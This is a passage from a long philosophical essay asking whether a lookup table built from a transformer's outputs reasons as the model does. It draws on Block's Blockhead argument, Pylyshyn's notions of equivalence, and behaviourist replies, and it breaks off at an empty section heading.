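# Does a lookup table built from a language model's outputs reason as the model does?

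## A transformer, its lookup table and the meanings of reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and it writes answers, computer code and mathematical proofs by picking one piece after another. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A lookup table is much simpler. It stores inputs, each paired with an output, so that a program can fetch the output for a given input without computing it.

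A transformer can take in only finitely many different texts, so someone with unlimited storage could run the model once on each of them and record the results in a table. The table alone would then return exactly what the model would have returned for every input. People who say that the model reasons tend to resist saying the same of the table, and it isn't obvious what justifies the difference. The puzzle is older than language models. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this sort to argue against judging minds by their behaviour. Transformers make the puzzle unusually exact, because the function that the table would have to copy is fully defined.

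### What a transformer computes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The tokens so far make up the context. A transformer can use only a limited number of them, and this limit is called its context window. When a text is longer than the window, the oldest tokens drop out.

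Suppose the context is "The capital of France is". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a single list *h*, a few thousand numbers long, that summarises the context. Every token *v* in the vocabulary has a list of its own, *u_v*, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token a score, *z_v*. A last step turns the scores into probabilities:

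P(*v* | context) = exp(*z_v*) / Σ exp(*z_w*), where the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary.

The result is one positive number per token, and the numbers add up to 1. "Paris" presumably gets a large one.

The constants in this arithmetic are the model's weights. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same context always leads to the same probabilities. A trained transformer therefore computes a fixed mapping, its next-token function, from contexts to probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, adds it to the context and applies the function again. Many models write out intermediate steps, their "chain of thought", before they answer, also one token at a time.

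A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of L tokens has V + V² + … + V^L possible contexts. A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a window of two has 3 + 9 = 12. For a real model the total is finite but extremely large, and the last term is so much larger than the others that *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) gives the total as about V^L.

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Zekri and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a transformer writing text is a Markov chain, because its window is limited and the whole window can count as the state. The theorem concerns only what the next token depends on, and puts no limit on how much computation goes into the probabilities. The name can therefore mislead readers who associate it with crude programs that pick each word from counts of which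 words tend to follow which.

A table can reproduce a chatbot's answers even though they often vary for the same question, because the variation comes from a separate step that picks each token at random. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, each piece as long as the token's probability. A random number between 0 and 1 acts as a dart, and the token whose piece it hits comes next. The table needs to hold only the lengths of the pieces, since the transformer sets those and the dart carries no information about language. Given the same series of random numbers, the model and the table will write the same text, token for token.

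A program can also apply the common "temperature" setting to the table's stored probabilities as easily as to ones the model has just computed. The setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 1.

### Filling the table

Programmers usually build a lookup table as a hash map. Each entry has a key, here a context, and a value, here the list of probabilities that the model gives for that context. A hash function converts the key into a number that identifies a slot in memory. The program goes to that slot, checks that the key stored there is the right one (two keys can land on the same slot) and returns the value without searching through the other entries. The hash function calculates only where to look. A good one sends "Tom is a cat" and "Tom is a bat" to unrelated slots, without tracking what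 either sentence is about.

The table, then, also carries out a process between input and output, though a different one from the transformer's. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn counts hash-coded lookup as an algorithm like any other. It relies on a basic ability to fetch one symbol when given another that serves as its address. The machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, which stores its symbols in a row on a tape, lacks that ability and would have to imitate it with a series of other operations.

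A full table has an entry for every context the model can take. To fill it, we run the model once on each context and store the output probabilities. The weights are then unnecessary, and no test of outputs alone can distinguish the table from the model. Timing them might, but the time a system takes is evidence about how it works and is not part of its output.

A partial table has entries for only some contexts, like a cache of answers to common questions. Even a table that left out only nonsense would be partial. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* points out that only a small part of the vocabulary can sensibly follow a word such as "cat", so real language contains far fewer than V^L contexts. But a user can paste in gibberish, and the transformer will still return probabilities for what comes next, while a table without that entry will return nothing.

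Some arguments about language models concern a different table, one filled from the training text. Aboulalaâ explains that nobody uses the frequencies in the training text as the model because they give probability zero to anything new. The text covers a vanishingly small share of the possible sequences, and a table of it cannot apply what it records about one context to a similar one. A transformer does this by giving similar summaries *h* to contexts with similar continuations. The objection is sound for a table of training text, but it doesn't apply to the full table of a model's outputs, which also holds the model's responses to texts that nobody has written.

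*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an online essay, imagines a black box that seems to calculate some function, and notes that a finite number of observed cases can never show that the box isn't looking up the answers. The essay proposes to call a box "actually calculating" if it contains a finite program that returns the right output for every possible input. This definition excludes finite lookup tables when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because a finite table can't cover them all. But a transformer has a finite number of possible inputs, so its full lookup table also counts as calculating. Any difference between the transformer and its table must therefore be something other than which inputs they handle correctly.

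### Seven times eight

A smaller case makes the difference easier to see. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta compares two chips that multiply single digits. One is a memory with 100 cells. It turns the two digits into an address and reads out the cell there, which for (7, 8) holds 56. The other is a small arithmetic circuit that shifts and adds.

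To multiply 7 by 8, the circuit uses the binary form of 7, which is 111, or 4 + 2 + 1. It shifts 8 one place to get 16 and another place to get 32, since each shift doubles a binary number. Each 1 in 111 adds one of these numbers to the total, giving 8 + 16 + 32 = 56. A register, a small store inside the circuit, holds the running total, which is 8, then 24, then 56. For 5 × 8, the circuit would leave out the 16, because 5 is 101 in binary, and get 40.

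The circuit and the memory give the same 100 answers, but only the circuit computes the 24 on the way and then uses it to get the answer. Such a value is called an intermediate variable, and its presence shows when something breaks. Wiping the memory cell for (7, 8) loses only that product. If the circuit loses the step that adds the doubly shifted number, 7 × 8 comes out as 24, and every other product with a first factor of 4, 5, 6 or 7 also comes out too small, unless the second factor is 0. More products are affected because the circuit uses one mechanism for many questions, while each memory cell is used for only one.

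A program can fill a lookup table, so nobody has to build it by hand. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on giant lookup tables and consciousness, gives the example of multiplying numbers from 1 to 100. A programmer can run an algorithm for each multiplication, or compute all 10,000 products beforehand and look them up. Programmers choose the table when a function has few possible inputs and they expect to use it often.

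Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do it with the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The two chips are only weakly equivalent, and so are a transformer and its full table. Two transformers can also compute the same function and differ internally. Aboulalaâ notes that swapping units around within a network changes the list of weights but not the probabilities. That difference is trivial, unlike the difference between adding numbers and fetching a stored answer.

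The distinction mattered to Pylyshyn because psychologists want to explain behaviour, and a program that merely reproduces it may work differently. His later essay *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) gives the example of an electro-mechanical calculator that is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. An explanation of that speed has to describe the calculator's method, including whether somebody computed and stored some results in advance, which a list of correct logarithms doesn't show.

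In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) use "strong" more loosely, calling two systems strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of process, such as trying and revising, or withholding an answer while the matter is uncertain. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and set it aside as too demanding, since a brain and a transformer are unlikely to share an algorithm. Pylyshyn's original sense is more useful for comparing a transformer with its table, because it concerns algorithms and basic operations, and the two differ in both. But Richardson and colleagues have a point that his standard is demanding. If reasoning required strong equivalence with a person in Pylyshyn's sense, nothing built differently from a person could reason, and by the same standard two pupils who multiply by different methods could not both be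 multiplying.

### Three things "reasoning" can mean

Someone who says a system has reasoning properties may mean that its outputs are correct, agree with one another, and change when the premises change. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines two of these features precisely. If a text is changed in a way that preserves its logic, such as by renaming the people in a puzzle, the model's probabilities should change by no more than some small number ε. And where a rule of logic leads from premises to a conclusion (from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains" to "the match is off"), the model should give the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. Both ε and δ depend only on the next-token function, so the full table gets exactly the same scores as the model and makes the same mistakes.

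The word can also mean a process. Dictionaries and psychologists tend to define reasoning as thinking something through logically and systematically. Højer complains that language model researchers rely on the prestige of that definition while applying the word to a format of output. Højer concludes that models do "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction from data, and do not reason, partly because a model is a fixed mapping from contexts to probabilities that reproduces regularities in its training data without any guarantee of logical consistency.

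The lack of a guarantee is a fair point about outputs, but the fixed mapping is not enough to tell whether the model reasons. A program that proves theorems by applying explicit rules of logic to inputs of limited length is also a fixed mapping from finitely many inputs to outputs, and someone could store it in a table too. To learn what process produces a mapping, one has to look at the system that computes it.

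Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models work partly through internal representations or entirely by memorisation and a kind of randomised table lookup. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, using it enables behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman argues that language models meet these conditions in at least some cases, but takes no position on whether they think or understand. Representations in this sense fall short of reasoning, but they are the sort of ingredient that people who understand reasoning as a process look for.

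A third possibility is to apply the word "reasoning" to the table's answers because of how they were produced. Every entry in the full table records a run of the transformer. Yudkowsky, writing about consciousness rather than reasoning, imagines a table computed in advance from a complete description of a human brain, and traces its remarks about consciousness back to the conscious process that filled it. If the transformer reasons, one could likewise say that its table's answers are products of reasoning, whatever happens during lookup. This claim concerns only the origin of the entries, since the outputs and the lookup would be the same if those entries had arisen by chance.

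### Three claims that cannot all be true

With one meaning of "reasons" held fixed throughout, the puzzle comes down to a conflict between three claims:

- The transformer reasons.
- Its full table does not reason.
- Two systems with the same input-output function are alike in whether they reason.

Three claims each have some appeal: the transformer reasons, its lookup table does not, and two systems that compute the same function either both reason or both don't. Any two of these claims rule out the third. If the first and third are true, the table reasons. If the second and third are true, the transformer doesn't. If the first and second are true, two systems can compute the same function and differ in whether they reason.

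On the behavioural view, whether a system reasons depends only on its actual and possible outputs for given inputs. Someone who holds this view must accept the claim about sameness of function and reject one of the others, usually the claim that the table does not reason. They then have to explain why it seems so obvious that looking up a stored answer is not thinking.

On the process view, which Block calls psychologism, whether a system reasons depends at least partly on how it produces its outputs. People who hold this view reject the claim about sameness of function, so they can say that the transformer reasons and the table does not. But the view alone doesn't establish this, because the transformer's process might not qualify as reasoning either. The view also needs a criterion for which processes qualify, one less strict than Pylyshyn's strong equivalence but stricter than counting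 every process.

Sceptics about language models reject the claim that the transformer reasons. They have two arguments for this, which are hard to combine. The first is that the way a transformer works falls short of reasoning, and it doesn't involve the table. The second is that the table plainly doesn't reason and the model has the same function, so the model doesn't reason either. This second argument assumes the behavioural view that two systems with the same function either both reason or both don't. Yet sceptics usually deny that the table reasons because it only fetches stored answers, which is a fact about its process. If process matters for the table, it also matters for the transformer, and having the same function as the table isn't enough to show that the transformer doesn't reason.

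Those who think that whether something reasons depends on its history can say either that the model reasoned while filling the table, which merely preserves the results, or that the table itself reasons because of where its entries came from. Either way, they give up the claim about sameness of function, at least if they deny that a table filled by chance reasons. The second answer oddly implies that, of two tables with identical contents, one filled by the model and the other by chance, only the first would reason, and that inspecting the tables could not show which one was which.

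## Block's thought experiment against judging by behaviour

The best-known argument for the process view concerns a machine much like the full table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a device that can converse about anything by looking up replies that people stored in it beforehand. He judged that it doesn't think, and took this to refute the behavioural view. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not how clever someone is, so the argument applies directly to reasoning.

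The idea behind Block's thought experiment was in print by 1956. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Claude Shannon and John McCarthy's remark that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. Block later worked out in detail which definitions such a machine refutes.

### A capacity to respond sensibly

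Block first looked for the best way to define intelligence by behaviour. He started with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. If intelligence means passing the test, a machine that fails for some irrelevant reason is unintelligent by definition. Defining it as a disposition to pass avoids this, but still relies on human judges, who might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in only about 200 lines of code, yet his own secretary asked him to leave the room before talking to it. The program worked mostly by picking out key words, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the father.

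Block therefore drops the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" series of replies without circularity. He also replaces the disposition to give such replies with the capacity to give them, because a person who is paralysed, or who thinks it wise to seem stupid, has the capacity without the disposition. On the resulting view, which he calls the neo-Turing test conception, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs, including questions that nobody happens to ask.

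This definition avoids an objection that had worked well against behaviourist accounts of pain, which is that an actor can behave exactly like someone in pain and feel nothing. Pretending perfectly to be intelligent, whatever anyone says to you, seems to take intelligence. Block's machine is meant to be something unintelligent that can do it.

### The machine that searches stored conversations

There are finitely many series of sentences that a person could type in an hour, and some of them read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. Block supposes that a large and clever team with "a very large grant" could in principle list all of these conversations. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer throughout as his Aunt Bertha would if her nephew sat her down at a teletype.

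The machine keeps this list on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

A second version stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, and conversations with the same beginning share a branch. In an example from McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the judge types "It's so sunny today" and the machine answers that the forecast was for rain. McDermott notes that because the machine's replies are fixed in advance, the judge's remarks alone are enough to find the next one. He also adds timing, which Block left out. A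 person would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a convincing table has to store when to type each character.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work credits the name to Frank Jackson.

### The premise that carries the weight

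The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the neo-Turing test conception is right, anything that has the capacity to respond sensibly to every verbal input is intelligent.
2. A machine that searches stored conversations could have this capacity.
3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the neo-Turing test conception is wrong.

The opening premise only spells out the definition. Block says the machine need only be logically possible, even if nobody could ever build it, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, one can perhaps resist the argument only by denying that the machine is logically possible or by saying that it would be intelligent. The entry does not treat the second reply as absurd, because the machine at least processes information, and its processing produces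 the right behaviour.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the judgement that the machine does not think. Block doesn't prove this. He describes how the machine works and expects readers to agree. Even McDermott, who rejects the argument, says that nearly everyone who hears it accepts the conclusion. In a footnote, Block explains that most of his early replies to objections are meant to find the source of this reaction, which he attributes to the machine's "extremely simple information processing".

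Block needs that diagnosis because refuting a definition isn't enough to establish psychologism. He also needs an intelligent system that behaves as the machine does, to show that two systems can behave the same way while their processing alone makes one intelligent and the other not. He admits that he hasn't quite provided one, and suggests that the programmers could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a scientific theory of her. He must also show that the processing makes the difference. He denies in passing that the machine's origin matters, while *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour.

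### Martians and chauvinism

Block uses a story about Martians to answer the worry that, if processing matters, only things with minds built like ours can think. We trade with the Martians, enjoy their films and publish their articles in our journals, and find no difference between their behaviour and ours. Psychologists from both planets then compare findings and discover that the mechanisms underlying the behaviour are very different.

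Block illustrates this kind of difference with two designs for a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. One stores the sentences in English and applies rules of inference to them directly. The other first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. If humans and Martians differed in a whole series of such choices, Block says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians think.

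His psychologism is compatible with this because it is only the claim that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour. It leaves open how many kinds can. It is therefore a much weaker requirement than Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which the Martians would fail.

### Four replies to critics

A behaviourist may object that we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do, and that Block has changed the concept by adding a condition about what happens inside them. Block replies that our ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead us, as when a chess player secretly copies a master's moves. He also borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's idea that something can have all the familiar marks of a natural kind without belonging to it. We don't redefine "gold" when we say that fool's gold isn't gold, even though it looks like gold.

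The appeal to natural kinds is open to the charge of chauvinism again. If "intelligence" names the kind of processing that humans do, another species could have its own word, "shmintelligence", for the kind that it does, and it's unclear why ours would be better. Block answers that he objects to the machine because it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, not simply because it differs from us. He admits that he can't say much about what richness is, but argues that he doesn't need to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it works only if the machine is as clearly unintelligent as a paper clip is lifeless.

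Block isn't sure what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine. "Intelligence" may refer to whatever processing humans do, in which case he would have to call the machine intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can concede that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Block thinks the supposition about humans is about as far-fetched, since it would require someone long ago to have recorded his arguments, along with responses to them, and put both into his readers' brains. Experiments in cognitive psychology are also evidence against it.

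This reply weakens Block's argument, because if a discovery about human brains could make the machine intelligent, then the way it works doesn't by itself rule out intelligence. In a footnote, Block sets out a stricter position, that anything intelligent must meet some minimal description and that string searchers don't meet it. People who discovered that they were string searchers would then have to conclude that they had never had a thought. The position is consistent, but I doubt that many of them would accept it.

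Finally, the machine can only handle conversations up to a fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. A critic may answer that our language mechanisms could go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block can accept this because it appeals to mechanisms for memory and motivation, which a behaviourist's definition is not allowed to mention. If the critic supposes only that people never die of natural causes, then for all anyone knows they might still run out of memory, unless they can erase what they have stored.

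The objection is even weaker against a table built from a transformer's outputs, because the table has the same context window as the model and so can continue a conversation for as long as the model can.

### What "richness" could mean

Block hints only that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. His closing examples make it harder to tell what he means. He imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including those in your typing fingers. Another computer does the same with your neurons, and a third with your psychological mechanisms, using some perfected future theory. Each computer could control a robot that behaves as you would, but Block suspects that none of them thinks.

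Suppose somebody asks you who your favourite philosopher is, and you reflect and say "Heraclitus". The robot with the psychological theory turns the question into a description, deduces from the theory that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and makes that sound. Block asks us to replace the robot's computer with a tiny person who knows only Chinese and works from a Chinese manual about your mind. This person would understand neither the question nor the answer. Block then asks why we should suppose that the robot has any thoughts when a computer does the same job.

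These machines calculate a great deal, so if they don't think, richness can't simply be a large amount of processing. Block offers a better candidate in another footnote, where he suggests that the causal relations among such machines' states don't mirror those among our mental states. But a program that updates its record of each of your mental states from its records of the others seems to mirror those relations, unless calculating a causal relation from a description doesn't count as having it. The mirroring would also have to be loose enough for the Martians to qualify. Block says he lacks the space to argue the case properly, and he later retreated from it. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim about simulators "goes too far".

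Block's retreat from the claim that simulators don't think matters for language models. If the claim were true, a sceptic could argue that a transformer might not reason, even though its processing is nothing like lookup, because it merely calculates what a person would write. Without that claim, Block's case rests on the string searcher and so covers only one very simple kind of process.

According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block thinks that being intelligent means having a certain computational property, and that empirical research has to find out which one. They say he counts some strange systems as intelligent, such as a robot controlled by a billion people with radios who together reproduce the functional organisation of a mind. His doubts about that robot concern conscious experience. So on his view a machine needs the right computations to reason, but it needn't be made of living tissue.

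### The argument applied to a transformer

If the full table does not reason, then implementing the transformer's next-token function is not sufficient for reasoning. It is easier to show that such a table is possible here than in Block's version, because the model's weights already determine every entry, sensible or not. There, someone has to decide which replies are sensible or what Aunt Bertha would say.

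Block's argument does not support the claim that the transformer reasons. One could equally take his machine to show that fluent conversation is poor evidence of reasoning, whether in the transformer or the lookup table.

McDermott would reject the claim that the table plainly doesn't reason. He thinks people reach it by looking at the small program that searches the table, when they should compare the whole table to a person. If a program could model a human mind, he argues, automatic steps could convert it into a table covering an hour of conversation. The table would be an optimised version of the program with a shorter lifespan, and we should attribute to it whatever mental states we attribute to the program. This describes a transformer's table quite well, since making one only requires running the model.

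However, the conversion keeps only the outputs, not the steps that produced them. A table entry of 56 doesn't include the 24 that the arithmetic circuit computed along the way. McDermott's conclusion holds only if mental states don't depend on such steps, which defenders of the process view dispute. He does show that calling the search program trivial isn't a sufficient argument.

### Does the table lack internal structure?

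A lookup table has internal structure in the literal sense, though people often shorten Block's argument to the claim that a table cannot reason because it has none. A hash map has keys, slots and a function that connects them, and Block's tree has branches that record which remarks can follow which. McDermott points out that any digital computer running for a limited time passes through finitely many states, and that a program that modelled a mind would almost certainly never repeat one. The program's possible histories would therefore form a tree too.

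A table can even use intermediate results, as long as they are in the text. If a model multiplies 7 by 8 in a written chain of thought, its table will write out the same steps. Once an intermediate result such as "24" is in the text, it is part of the key for the next lookup, and changing it to "25" could change what comes next. But the table has no intermediate values within a single lookup.

So the short version needs a further premise about what structure reasoning requires and why the table lacks it. Block's argument doesn't supply one, since it doesn't specify what makes a structure "rich enough". Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, examines several candidates and rejects them all. He holds that cognition depends only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, and that Blockhead therefore has beliefs and desires.

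One candidate criterion comes from the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who object that Blockhead is static. Its responses are mostly written down in advance, and all that changes is which node of the tree is active. Experience and thought, by contrast, keep changing how a person will respond. Pelczar replies that Blockhead's later responses do depend on its earlier ones, because these determine the active node. Either way, the criterion doesn't separate a transformer from its table, because a transformer's weights are also fixed in advance, and in both systems an earlier remark affects a later answer by being part of the context.

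Inference looks more promising. Suppose you conclude that the sun is about to rise because the rooster is crowing and it crows only at sunrise. You have reasoned only if your conclusion depends on your other two beliefs. Pelczar identifies beliefs with patterns of input and output, so he says Blockhead's states can depend on one another in the same way. But the table's entries don't depend on a shared mechanism, as the arithmetic circuit's products do. If reasoning requires such general mechanisms, the table doesn't reason, but a transformer might if it contains them.

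*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a premise about storage instead. It gives a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each a score of log₂ *m* / (*m* × *b*), which falls as the table grows. The multiplication chip with 100 seven-bit memory cells would score about 0.009, and a Blockhead with one response for every possible 100-word conversation would score almost zero. This proposal is at least exact about what is wrong with a table. Pelczar's answer to all such proposals is that they measure economy. We can imagine creatures that do everything we do with more efficient brains, and their existence wouldn't show that we don't think.

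Of these candidates, shared mechanisms fit Block's hint about abstract principles best, and researchers can look for them inside a trained model. But a transformer doesn't necessarily pass the test just because it isn't built as a table. Training might have left it with many memorised answers and few general procedures. Yetman thinks that whether this happened is a more fundamental question than Block's.

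## The case that behaviour settles whether a system reasons

People who hold the behavioural view say that a model reasons if it would respond well to whatever anyone asked, whether training gave it general procedures or memorised answers. They say the same of anything else that would respond in the same way. Block's machine can make this view look like an oversight, but there are older and better reasons for holding it.

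### Reasons for judging by behaviour

Turing gave his main reason for judging machines by their behaviour in 1950, in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. We follow a "polite convention" that everybody thinks instead of arguing the point with each person we meet, and Turing saw no good reason to withhold that convention from a machine that could sustain a conversation.

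Turing also considered a simple trick that comes close to a lookup table. Jefferson had dismissed some machines as easy contrivances, and Turing took him to mean things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on at the right moment. Turing's remedy was to ask more questions. In his opinion, a machine was no easy contrivance if it could explain why "a spring day" wouldn't scan in place of "a summer's day" and could keep giving answers like that. More questions expose a recording or any small partial table, but they can't expose a full table.

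In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that an intelligent act is an outward act plus a hidden act of thinking that guides it. The hidden act can itself be done well or stupidly, so it would need another hidden act to guide it, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that we call a performance intelligent because of the way the person performs, which includes what they would do in other circumstances. When a drunk chess player makes one brilliant move, spectators attribute it to luck because his other moves are terrible, which they learn by watching him play rather than by looking inside his head.

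The regress is a good argument against requiring an intelligent act behind every intelligent act, but not against a process view that requires only intermediate steps. Those steps can be mechanical, as they are when the arithmetic circuit computes 24 on its way to 56.

Ryle's chess player also shows why behaviourists talk about dispositions and not just about what somebody has done. Something can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it, as Block points out in a reading for the edX course *24.09x Minds and Machines*. He adds that behaviourists must describe the inputs and outputs without using mental words, or they will be defining one mental notion by another. This is unusually easy to do for a transformer, because its next-token function maps strings of tokens to lists of numbers. The behaviourist still has to say which of these functions count as reasoning, and "the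 ones that give sensible answers" would bring back a mental word.

In 1976 the philosopher Michael Dummett made a similar claim about language, which Block quotes as an example of a non-behaviourist resisting psychologism. Dummett imagined a Martian who learned a human language and a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker. He held that we could credit either with implicit knowledge of what the language means, with as much right as we credit a human, even if its internal mechanism were entirely different from ours. Block would agree about the Martian. He and Dummett disagree only about a robot that works by lookup, and nothing in Dummett's examples suggests such a robot.

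*Seven anti-behaviorist cases* (2025), a blog post, defends the behavioural view and addresses the lookup table directly. Its argument starts from how people learn mental words. We can't read minds, so we learned to say that someone is sad or doubtful by watching what they do, and listeners use what we say to predict what that person will do next. The blogger infers that such words convey information only about behaviour, not about anything hidden behind it, and so apply to Martians, to language models and to a friend whose brain turns out to run on a lookup table. The blogger also points out that human language didn't develop among people who could tell apart two algorithms with the same outputs.

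This argument needs more support, because the way people learn a word may not determine what it applies to. Block's example of fool's gold suggests that a word learned from appearances can refer to whatever usually underlies them.

The argument is harder to dismiss when it starts from how we judge people in everyday life. When a colleague finds the flaw in a proof, we credit her with reasoning without first scanning her brain. It looks like a double standard to accept behaviour as evidence from her but require evidence about mechanisms from a machine.

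A defender of the process view can reply that the colleague's behaviour is only evidence of how she thinks, and could mislead us as the moves of Block's cheating chess player do. The behaviourist can answer that someone who copied or memorised the answers would fail on different questions, so the cheating is still a fact about behaviour, if behaviour includes what the cheat would have done on those questions.

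That answer is right about real cheats. It also means that ordinary practice can't decide the case of the full table. In ordinary life, a bad process eventually shows up in what people do, so we have never had to choose between judging by process and judging by behaviour.

### Ben-Yami's defence of behaviourism

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the conversation machine lacks intelligence. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, however, he argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, and that the nature of its internal processes is irrelevant. On his account, the example even supports some version of behaviourism. He endorses Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

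The reply works only if something is wrong with how the machine uses language. One possible objection is that the machine only types. It discusses the weather but never looks out of the window or fetches an umbrella, so perhaps its words aren't connected to anything as a speaker's are. Another is that it can converse only for a limited time. Whether such failings are serious enough to deny intelligence to Block's machine is debatable.

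Defects in behaviour can't distinguish a transformer from its full table, though, because the two produce the same text in the same circumstances. Anything missing from the table's use of language is also missing from the model's. This remains true if software lets the model run programs or steer a robot by writing commands. The table will write the same commands, and the results will come back as text in its context, for which it already has an entry. So Ben-Yami's strategy counts against the table only if it also counts against the model. If engineers improved the model until its behaviour had no defects, its table would have none either, and someone who still felt that the table doesn't think would have to look for the reason in its internal workings.

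### Both reason, or neither does

If behaviour settles whether a system reasons, then a language model and its lookup table either both reason or both don't. To decide which, supporters of this view have to judge the outputs.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They write about "reasoning models", which companies train to work through a problem in text before answering, and they count OpenAI's o1 as the first. Such a model typically starts by imitating worked solutions that people have written. Further training then rewards it for steps that people prefer, or for answers that a program can check. The resulting system writes out a line of thought, tests it, finds mistakes and tries another.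 On Kempt and Lavie's view, imitating the steps of a person who is thinking a problem through can be a way of thinking it through.

They don't claim that this is all there is to human reasoning. They call the models' reasoning brittle, since one wrong step spoils what follows, and trace this to a lack of common sense and of contact with the world. But they also think critics compare the models with the wrong people. Few of us reason like Aristotle or Terence Tao. Much of what we do is quick and habitual, and we often follow a method we copied from somebody without grasping why it works.

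Kempt and Lavie don't discuss lookup tables, but if reasoning is purely behavioural, the table reasons too, because it produces the same false starts and corrections as the model. Their definition complicates this conclusion because it requires solving problems by "one's own" capacity, and the table arguably relies on the transformer's. But a behaviourist can't make that objection, because whose capacity it was depends on history or mechanism.

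Kempt and Lavie also cite a finding by other researchers that raises a different difficulty. On some tasks, a model does just as well when it writes meaningless filler instead of reasoning steps, but fails when it writes neither. The text then contains only filler and a correct answer, with no imitation of thinking. Kempt and Lavie treat this as a sign of computation unlike a human's. Anyone who thinks the model still reasoned can't locate that reasoning in the written steps, and will want to know what the model computed while it wrote the filler.

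Højer disagrees, because he thinks the written steps are only a format of output. He cites work in which even invalid steps improved a model's answers on certain tasks. He describes the model as an "implicit" Markov kernel, a rule that assigns next-token probabilities to every context. The kernel is implicit because nobody writes out the full table of probabilities, and the model's weights generate each row on request.

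This leads easily to the common argument that a language model is only a lookup table computed on demand and so can't be reasoning. Højer puts it less crudely. He asks whether the complicated arithmetic inside a transformer should change how we think of what it does. As a precedent he mentions earlier networks that learned a list of numbers for each word, which were impressive but turned out to be doing something familiar. The computer scientists Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that these networks were approximately breaking down a large table of word statistics into smaller tables. The large table records how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict.

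The proof about word lists is a good precedent, but it supports a different lesson. It came from studying what the training procedure drives the network to compute, not from the fact that a table could reproduce the network's outputs, which is true of any program with finitely many inputs. A pocket calculator is, in this sense, a table of sums computed on demand, and it still adds. The disagreement is about what "on demand" involves, because an arithmetic circuit differs from a memory chip in what it does when it receives an input.

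Højer's stronger evidence is that models break logical rules, for instance by changing their answer when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. Because this evidence is about outputs, it counts equally against the lookup table, and a behaviourist can accept it. It also becomes outdated as models improve, whereas an argument based on what a transformer is would not.

### The Kleiner–Hoel dilemma

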